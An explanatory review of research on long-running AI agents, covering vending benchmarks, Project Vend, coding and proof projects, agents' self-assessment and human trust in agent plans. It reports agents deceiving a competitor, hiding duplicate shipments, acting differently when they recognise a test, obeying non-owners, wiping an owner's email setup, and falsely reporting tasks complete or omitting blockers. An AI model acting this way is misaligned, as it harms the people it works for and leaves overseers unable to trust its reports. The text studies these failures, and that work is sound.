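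In results from November, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5.2 had recognised the test and wrote that it remembered the paper's description of how prices affect sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. Some suspicion was justified, since the simulation contains dishonest suppliers. But Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the low score. The balance therefore partly reflects how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, which may differ from how it would run a real shop.

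A high balance can also hide conduct that an owner would object to. Under the system prompt, only the agent's bank balance counts. Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competitor that it was paying $1.00, which the competitor then matched. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, where it could follow the policy in later steps. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with machines at several sites, argues more generally that a final outcome gives little information about why an agent succeeded or failed. It also scores how the agent runs each site.

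### Project Vend, phase one

Agents in the simulation acted dishonestly to increase profit, but an agent running a real shop favored its customers over profit. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the company's chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

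It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees persuaded it to give out discount codes and to sell tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

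The discounts show that an agent can state a plan and then fail to keep to it. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to grant requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant.

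Each discount was also a small version of the trap in the theory of greedy choice, because it pleased a customer immediately and the loss appeared only when someone added up the month. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes the same pattern in other real machines, where agents regularly put pleasing customers before making money. One agent sold credits for later use at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from its customers on very bad terms. No agent had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff intervened regularly.

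### Project Vend, phase two

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. The shop became profitable, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported, and opened branches in other cities.

One of the most useful changes was that the harness now made Claudius look up an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to quote a low price straight away and find out the cost later. The change fits Wang, Wu and colleagues' argument for lookahead, because the model now had this information before it committed to a price.

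A second agent, acting as chief executive to keep Claudius focused on profit, helped less than one might expect. Discounts fell, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on similar models with similar inclinations, and at night they sometimes drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

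Employees could still manipulate the shop, and its agents still made legal mistakes. For example, the agents favored signing a contract that fixed the price of onions for later delivery, until somebody told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Nobody had thought to include the ban in their instructions.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the shop's recovery. Still, the recovery shows that an agent can run a small shop at a profit when people design its surroundings carefully and remain available.

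### Agents with real accounts

Anthropic's employees enjoyed testing their shopkeeper's limits, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied that kind of probing. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory environment, making both ordinary requests and attacks. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts, files, a command line and access to Discord.

The paper documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases they reported that a task was complete when the system's state showed otherwise.

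In one of these, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its entire local email setup, which its owner needed, and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server, so the report concealed the agent's failure to delete it.

In another case, researchers asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and the exchange continued for at least nine days. Like BabyAGI in 2023, the agents had a rule for what to do next but no stopping condition.

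A case like this proves that a failure can happen and shows the steps that lead to it, which developers need to know to prevent it. It doesn't show how often the failure happens. Twenty people were looking for failures and picked representative ones, so the count of eleven depends on how hard they looked and how many they chose to publish. The paper claims only to establish that the vulnerabilities exist.

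Repeated runs allow better estimates, but five or six are very few. An agent that breaks down in 45% of its runs still has a 5% chance of completing five without a breakdown, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Five successful simulated years of running a vending business therefore don't rule out a serious failure rate.

### Two large coding projects

Software developers have reported the most ambitious successes. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic from early 2026. Sixteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They worked in parallel for two weeks, through nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build version 6.9 of Linux for three types of processor.

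Each agent picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder, and moved on to another when it was done, all without a master plan or a manager. Carlini did not write the compiler's code, but he helped substantially by building the harness, assembling the tests, and changing both when the agents ran into trouble.

At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. This no longer worked when they turned to Linux, because building it is one large task. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the bug was elsewhere. If it failed, the agents had only a small set of files to search. They could then look for different bugs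 in different files.

Later, new features often broke old ones, the same kind of conflict as in the three-block problem, where one subgoal undoes another. Carlini dealt with it by having software rerun the tests before accepting any change. The finished compiler still has to call GCC for one part of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

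Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on single projects, some of them for weeks. One group of agents spent close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

Cursor's first design let equal agents coordinate through a shared file, much as Carlini's did, but it worked badly. Agents kept tasks claimed for too long, and most avoided hard tasks in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the roles. Planners and sub-planners study the code and create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) compares this with how Anthropic's coding agent delegates to sub-agents.

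The browser, called FastRender, works to some extent, which is better evidence than its million lines of code. Line count measures effort, and an agent could raise it by writing the same feature twice. Willison tried FastRender on real websites and found the pages legible, with obvious glitches. The agents could consult the official web standards, which specify in detail what a browser should do. They also accepted a small, steady rate of errors and kept repairing them. Lin explains in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) that insisting on perfect code at every step would have slowed the whole group down.

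### A proof on the third day

The most striking success so far is in mathematics. In November, the startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its AI system had settled a question open since 2008. The system, built around instances of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

The conjecture concerns how much a single bit can matter. Take a polynomial $f$ of degree $d$ whose inputs are bits and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in $f$ when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. In PSI's example,

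$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The next most influential bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have an influence of 0.02 each. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the variance of $f$, however many bits there are.

A quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. If some bit always matters, an ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading only the important bits. The theorem therefore implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that most experts didn't expect such speedups to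 exist, and that the result doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

Judging a plan by how it reads was hard in this case. Aaronson had written about an earlier attempt in 2019 that turned out to contain an error. The new proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, so people still had to read it. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August have gone through the proof and are writing a shorter version for experts.

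PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. PSI's staff had built the system and chosen the problem, but the system itself produced the proof. No one had managed the task in eighteen years, so nobody can say how long it would take a skilled person, and METR's measure of task length is undefined for it.

### What the successes have in common

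The three projects differ in scale and subject, but their conditions were similar in several ways.

| Project | Length of run | Agents | What could expose errors | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks | 16 | Test suites, comparison with GCC | Building and changing the tests |
| Web browser | About a week | Hundreds or more | Web standards, running the code, a judge agent | Designing the agents' roles |
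| Aaronson-Ambainis proof | Third day of a run | Instances of one model | Lean | Building the system, choosing the problem |

A reliable checker makes it possible to profit from retries. If each independent attempt at a step succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With $s = 0.05$ and 60 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. But the agent benefits only if something can identify the successful attempt. If it has to choose at random, its chance remains 5%. A failed proof or a compiler that crashes also wastes only computing time, whereas an agent running a shop can't undo the sale of its tungsten at a loss. Retries won't help with a step that the model always gets wrong, and METR's repeated runs suggest that there are many such steps.

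The checks also came early. Carlini's agents learned within minutes that a change had broken something, so they could repair it before other work depended on it. At Anthropic's shop, by contrast, the first feedback on a foolish discount was positive, because the customer was pleased.

Finally, the work could be divided into parts that people or software could check separately. A compiler handles many separate language features, and a proof consists of smaller results that stay proved once Lean has accepted them. This mattered with Linux, where fifteen of the sixteen agents became almost useless once the work could no longer be divided.

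None of these conditions is strictly necessary. The best agents in *Vending-Bench 2* complete a simulated year without a separate checker or a chance to retry any day. But they see their sales and balance every morning, and most mistakes cost them only a few dollars. The same short routine of checking, ordering and restocking repeats all year, so the task requires very many actions but little nesting of subtasks.

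The successes may also resemble each other partly because of selection. Developers are more likely to start a two-week run when they have good tests, and more likely to publish a run that worked. Testing whether a checker makes the difference would require running the same project several times with it and several times without it. The published projects show that current agents can finish some very large pieces of work, but not how often they would succeed.

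Ordinary office work offers fewer of these advantages. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

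## Agents' forecasts and reports of their own success

When software cannot check a piece of work, the person who delegated it depends on the agent's report. A long run can contain thousands of actions, and few users will read more than the last message. The agent usually also decides when to stop and write that message. If an agent could tell its good runs from its bad ones, it could retry the bad ones or ask for help, which would partly make up for the lack of a software check.

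### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent organises ten lunches, and four of them go well. If it gave every lunch a 40% chance beforehand, its forecasts were perfectly *calibrated*, because its stated confidence matched its rate of success. But the forecasts don't help a manager decide which lunches to check.

Now suppose the agent forecast a 95% chance of success for each of the four lunches that went well and 85% for each of the six that didn't. These forecasts have perfect *discrimination*, meaning that every success got a higher forecast than every failure. But they are badly calibrated, because they average 89% when only 40% of the lunches succeeded.

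The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first agent, the same as guessing, and 1 for the second. For calibration, researchers sort the forecasts into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b p_b\,|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)|$$

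Here, $p_b$ is the share of forecasts in group $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of those that came true, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The first agent's error is 0, and the second's is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.53$.

The second agent is still more useful, because a manager who has seen a few of its results can treat any forecast below 90% as a likely failure. A record of past results is enough to correct poor calibration, but poor discrimination is harder to fix because rescaling the forecasts leaves them in the same order.

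### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but could not change it or run any tests. It made its estimate in one of four situations:

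1. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code.
2. During the work, it saw the record of the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
3. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch.
4. In a second kind of review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
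|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 75% of the run | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Review looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Nearly all these averages are far too high. In ordinary reviews, a developer who accepted every patch with an estimated chance of success of at least 70% would accept 72% of the patches that failed.

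Consulting another company's model would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterward, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success because the fix required the exact name of an internal option, which the agent might not know. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

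The evidence for the forecasts' advantage over the reviews is weak. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and if forecasts and reviews were equally good, the forecasts would still do better for all three models about one time in eight by chance.

Reviewers looking for bugs gave better-calibrated estimates than either the forecasts or the ordinary reviews. Another failed patch, for the Open Library website, added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the field again, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

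For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction to search for bugs seems only to have lowered the reviewer's estimates by about the same amount for all patches: 11 points on those that worked and 12 points on those that failed. Rescaling the estimates from its ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. An agent can get an error that low by answering "about 35%" every time, so the low error doesn't show that the reviewer can tell working patches from failing ones. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on patches that failed than on patches that worked, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

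The agents also lost confidence as the work went on. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. But the agents' estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. A harness that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that went on to succeed as well as runs that failed. At some checkpoints, GPT and Claude had a lower calibration error than in the bug search, probably because their falling averages happened to be near the true success rate at the time.

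### Household tasks with silent setbacks

The coding tasks can't show whether an agent knows how much progress it has made, because a patch is either right or wrong at the end. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on 100 tasks in simulated homes, ranging from simple gestures to jobs such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. Before every action, the agent listed the requirements it had met so far, predicted which ones it would meet by the end, and judged whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or set the task back. It also gave its confidence in each answer, and software compared the answers with the true state of the simulation.

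In about half of the runs, the simulator also interfered, for example by turning the lights back on or making the agent drop the mop. It gave no error message, so the agent had to notice the change in its next view of the room.

All eight models overestimated their progress, and the error grew as the work went on. In the later stages, their estimates exceeded actual completion by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The error grew partly because early progress is easy to judge. An agent that reports having finished nothing is usually right at that stage, but later it has to check whether its new actions worked and whether its earlier results still hold.

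Agents often counted an action as progress because it resembled the right one. One agent that had to eat bread picked up an eggplant and ate it instead. It reported with 99% confidence that picking up the eggplant was progress, and with 96% confidence that eating it was. Another dropped its bread, saw that its hand was empty and concluded that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor. The models found it especially hard to recognise when an action had set them back. When DeepSeek's agent dropped the mop it had just picked up, it reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

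Agents' mistakes in reporting progress also affected their forecasts. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted final completion rose by 31 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

### Where self-assessment works

The same experiment provides some of the better evidence that models can assess their own work. All eight models judged the outcome more accurately after the work than they had predicted it beforehand. They revised their forecasts from one report to the next only about one time in eight, but those revisions made the forecasts much more accurate on average.

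Yang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the models' confidence separated correct judgements from incorrect ones. Every model did better than chance on every kind of judgement, with scores from 0.53 to 0.93. The highest score was for GPT-6.1 Terra's judgements of its current progress, which had a calibration error of only 5%.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of the coding agents. An agent that correctly predicts its own failure counts as right here, and the mixture of simple gestures and long chores makes it easier to tell which answers are likely to be right. But most of the models could also rank their judgements by how likely they were to be right within a single run, where differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. On this measure, Terra scored 0.95 for judgements of current progress, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 0.56.

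Yang and colleagues fitted a simple correction to each model's results on some of the tasks and used it to rescale the model's estimates on the others. This helped every model. For forecasts made before the work, it cut the calibration error from 14–55% to 7–13%. A company that runs the same agent on similar jobs every week could do this with its own records, but a person using an agent once, to organise a retirement lunch for example, has no such records.

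None of the eight models was a flagship, and higher-tier models were not always more capable. Terra did better than Sol, from the same family, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at the tasks and at judging their progress. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how well the largest models would judge themselves.

### A failing experiment in a "strong state"

The household tasks allowed at most 15 rounds of decisions. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents AI research projects that lasted 12 hours or more. They took five papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked the agent to beat the existing methods. An agent based on GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own result.

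In one reinforcement learning project, a program learned from rewards and was scored by its return, the average total reward. The strongest method supplied to the agent had a return of 3,395. In one run, the researchers also gave the agent a hint describing the missing method, which trains the program partly on artificial experience, and the agent wrote a plan faithful to that method. Late in the run, when its return was about 17, the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state". Its final return was about 71.

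The generator of artificial experience had never produced anything, and the log showed an empty store at every checkpoint. The agent made its optimistic remarks after changing the code or launching a new job, when it had no new results. A single run cannot show how often agents misjudge a project this badly, though Garikaparthi and colleagues found milder cases in many other runs. This run is also a good example of a sound plan that did not indicate how the project would turn out.

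In a run with a different harness, Claude Code, the log of a training job stopped updating at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening. It noted that the time was stuck but decided that the computer was probably holding back the output, and it kept waiting even though the job had crashed.

Agents also sometimes wrongly concluded that their work had failed. One agent started three jobs in parallel, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

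### Obstacles missing from the report

Those agents seem to have misread their situation, but an agent can also recognise a problem and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

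GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early users complained that the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI thinks some of these users missed last-minute improvements, so the complaints are weak evidence about the released versions.

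OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests the models often had the information and could report it when told to. Better calibration would not solve this problem, because an agent can estimate its success accurately and still write a misleading summary. For the retirement lunch, a user could ask the agent to end with a list of everything it tried and failed to do. People who run the same models in another harness may have to write such instructions themselves.

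### Why agents overestimate their success

One possible explanation is that a model continues its own optimistic text. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a record full of wrong sums similarly led to further mistakes. But this can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the forecasters in the coding study were already far too confident before there was any work to describe, and the reviewers were too confident even though they saw only the patch, without the other agent's commentary.

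In the household tasks, each agent saw its earlier reports, and its confidence tended to rise after it had wrongly reported progress. That fits the explanation, but an agent that sincerely believes it has made progress should also become more confident. Replacing the earlier reports with neutral ones, while leaving the observations unchanged, could separate these two explanations.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. Gemini was less confident in its own patches (72%) than in GPT's (91%). Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism doesn't explain the general overconfidence.

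Missing feedback probably explains more of the overconfidence. The reviewers of the patches could not run tests, as a working coding agent normally can, so the study may exaggerate how overconfident a working agent would be. In the household tasks, all eight models generally became less confident after an explicit error message. The experiment with planted tool faults that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite is closer to a direct test, because it varied how visible the fault was. Agents reported open errors far more often than believable wrong values. But feedback is not enough if the agent explains it away, as the agent with the frozen log did.

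The wording of the request also affects agents' estimates. Both kinds of reviewer in the coding study had the same patch and the same access to the code, but those told to look for bugs gave estimates 12 to 15 points lower on average. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from asking whether the work is correct, which seems to prompt agents to look for reasons to say yes.

Training could explain all of this. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers prefer work that sounds finished, training will favour confident reports whether or not they are true. This is plausible, but none of these experiments changed how a model was trained, so they can't confirm it or rule it out. Kaddour and colleagues mention a method by Damani and colleagues (2025) that adds a reward for calibration during reinforcement learning. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with that reward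 and one without, and compare their reports on long projects to see how much of the overconfidence comes from the usual rewards.

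## How people judge an agent's plan

An agent's forecast is a poor guide to how a project will turn out, but the person who delegated the project can read the plan before the agent starts work. Two studies from February 2025 tested how well people judge such plans. In one, people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones, and in the other they caught many of the errors.

### Trust in sound and flawed plans

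In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an already old model. For each task, the agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and sub-steps, then carried it out in a simulation by turning each main step into one action. After reading the plan, participants said whether they trusted that it could lead to a correct outcome.

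The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. Three of the agent's plans earned a 5, and the other three had flaws:

- *Exchanging currency.* The user wanted two transactions. The plan put both under one main step, so the agent made only the first.
- *Paying a credit card bill.* The user gave only the last five digits of the card number, and the plan had no step for looking up the rest.
- *Booking a TV repair.* The last step was to notify the user, but the agent had no tool for this. In the run that the researchers print, it submitted the repair request twice.

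People's trust hardly depended on a plan's grade, with a rank correlation of 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The grade's correlation with a correct result was 0.40, so the plans contained useful evidence that most readers missed.

He et al. call a person's trust *calibrated* if the person trusts a plan with a grade of 5 or distrusts one with a lower grade. Depending on the task and the group, 3–27% of participants had calibrated trust on the tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75–97% on the tasks with sound plans. People who accept almost every plan would get the same scores, so the high scores on sound plans don't show that participants could recognise good plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 87% on average trusted them, whether the plans were flawed or sound.

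Half of the original plans were flawed. Someone who trusts a share $a$ of the plans, regardless of their quality, therefore has an average score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The actual average was 0.50. This is good evidence that participants couldn't tell the plans apart, but it doesn't show that they were too trusting, because someone who rejected every plan would also score 0.50.

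Measuring overestimation requires comparing trust with results. The table compares them for the 63 participants who could not change the plan or its execution.

| Task | Plan's grade | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

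On average, 87% of people trusted the plan and 54% got a correct outcome. The overestimation came from three of the six tasks. The credit card plan lacked a necessary step, but the agent usually completed the task anyway, so people who trusted the plan were mostly right about the outcome, even though they count as miscalibrated in the study. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent nearly always picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who trusted that plan count as calibrated, though they were almost always wrong about the outcome.

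Participants who answered "yes" might also have been less confident than the table suggests. They were asked whether the plan *can* lead to a correct outcome, and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance could honestly say yes.

Watching the agent work made people more careful, but many still trusted the process when it had failed. About half of these 63 participants trusted it after seeing the currency task carried out, although the agent had made only one of the two exchanges. For the trip to Japan, about 60% trusted a process that had chosen the wrong itinerary. People with more experience of automatic assistants judged the execution slightly less accurately.

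### Letting people fix the plan

About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, and most of these participants changed at least one plan. Some noticed the problem with the currency plan and split the step in two, which raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But others made correct plans worse. On the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not intervene in the execution. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average grade slightly and had no reliable effect on results. It also made the work more demanding and left people less confident in the plans, but their trust was no better calibrated.

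When people stepped in during execution, success rose from 6% to 23% on one task, the trip to Japan. The problem there was the agent's choice of itinerary rather than its plan, and people could see the mistake only after the agent had made it.

Even when its plan was good enough to be graded 5, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, or about a third. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details in an action, such as the wrong itinerary, and nearly half came from the agent failing to produce a valid action. The failure rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks, though. At least 108 of the 235 failures, and probably well over half, came from the trip to Japan, so the agent might have looked much more dependable with a different sixth task.

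Plans graded 3 or 4 led to correct results 59% of the time, not much less often than plans graded 5. Only the worst plans, graded 1 or 2, almost always failed. So a careful reader could have avoided some failures by rejecting the worst plans, but could not have predicted most of the others.

### When people are paid to find errors

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a formal puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Thirty people judged two plans from each of four planners, without knowing which planner had made each plan. One planner was the planning program Fast Downward, whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of these planners' plans to be wrong.

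People trusted Fast Downward, the correct planner, more than plain GPT-4o. Even before they learned whether a plan worked, their average trust was 5.7 out of 7 for Fast Downward and 4.0 for GPT-4o. Some of that gap may exist because people learned how the first of the two plans had turned out before they rated the second. But they also judged individual plans fairly well, correctly accepting or rejecting 88% of Fast Downward's plans and 76% of GPT-4o's. If they accepted GPT-4o's correct plans as often as Fast Downward's, they must have rejected about 64% of its wrong ones. In the study by He and colleagues, participants who couldn't edit the plans rejected only 13% of the flawed ones.

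The second GPT-4o planner came with explanations, such as which ball the robot had failed to move. People judged 88% of its plans correctly, a statistically significant improvement over the plain planner. But the comparison was unfair, because each explanation revealed whether the plan was right before people made their decision, while with the plain planner they found out only afterwards. More surprisingly, people still got 12% of the decisions wrong after being given the answer. The explanations didn't clearly change how much people trusted the planner.

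With the third planner, people could choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite the plan. Their average trust was 4.5, compared with 3.9 for the plain planner, and they judged 69% of the plans correctly, compared with 76%. Neither difference was significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and check it less carefully. That would be a serious problem for agents that constantly revise their plans, but thirty people judging two plans each are too few to establish it.

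Of the many differences between the two studies, how they paid participants seems especially important. Chen, Yang and colleagues paid a bonus for every plan a participant judged correctly. In the study by He and colleagues, participants earned five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, whether or not they had trusted the plan. Participants who couldn't edit the plans therefore had no financial reason to look for flaws. Even those who could edit had little to gain from a careful review, because five pence pays for only about 22 seconds of checking at the study's wage of £8.10 an hour.

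The robot puzzle is also easier to check because every rule is in front of the reader, who can follow the balls from room to room. Participants could find the flaw in the currency plan only if they remembered from the tutorial that the agent performs one action per main step. The plan mentions both exchanges and would be fine as instructions for a person.

### Why a fluent plan misleads

A good plan is usually evidence of a person's ability. Somebody who writes a detailed plan for a retirement lunch, with a reminder to ask about catering rules, has probably organised a few. A language model that has learned from many people's descriptions of events can write the same plan without being able to carry it out. The plan experiments by Oota and colleagues support this, since a plan's grade hardly predicted whether the agent succeeded. It is less clear that readers infer ability from an agent's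 plan as they would from a person's, because neither trust study varied who the participants thought had written the plan. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same plan, telling one that a colleague wrote it and the other that an agent did, and asking both for the chance of success.

Forecasts about people provide some related evidence. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions, many users ask about their own goals, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 of these markets. The outcomes came true 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. On a market's first day, traders lowered the prices for outside events towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they hardly did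 so for personal goals. One explanation is that traders could see the goal but knew little about the person's habits or progress. Someone who reads an agent's plan without a record of its past runs is in a similar position.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed even for people. Traders who had interacted with the person before did no better than strangers, although they should have known more. Markets on outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill, weren't overpriced, which suggests some of the optimism was goodwill. The error was also small compared with the gap in the study by He and colleagues. On Manifold, much of the correction came late and from the person whose goal it was. An agent's owner can't rely on the agent to make that correction, because agents tend to overestimate their own progress too.

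*Plans leave out the conditions they depend on.* "Pay the bill from the savings account" sounds complete, and only a reader who knows how the payment tool works would notice that the full card number is missing. Omissions are harder to notice than errors because nothing in the text draws attention to them. They aren't always fatal, though. In the case of the credit card plan, the agent completed the task 78% of the time without the missing step. A more capable agent would presumably fill more of these gaps, so readers who forgive them may be right more often as models improve.

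*Checking a plan takes more work than reading it.* Someone can read a ten-line plan in under a minute, but to check it, they must work out the state after each step and look up facts the plan takes for granted. For the lunch, they would have to phone the venue. One participant in the study by He and colleagues wrote that they had found planning hard and mostly left the default plans unchanged because "they looked fine". This explanation has the best support, because it also predicts that people will do better when checking is easy and earns a bonus, as it did with the robot puzzle. But the two studies used different tasks, models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running one of them twice and changing only the bonus would be a better test.

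Accepting a plan without checking it can be sensible if checking takes a lot of time. Suppose a flawed plan costs the user $20, and a check finds every flaw but takes time worth $3. The check is worth making only if more than 15% of plans are flawed. If a flawed plan would instead lose the user a nonrefundable $500 room, the check is worth making even if only one plan in 150 is flawed. People who skip checks may be making a reasonable choice about their time, based on a poor estimate of how often the agent fails.

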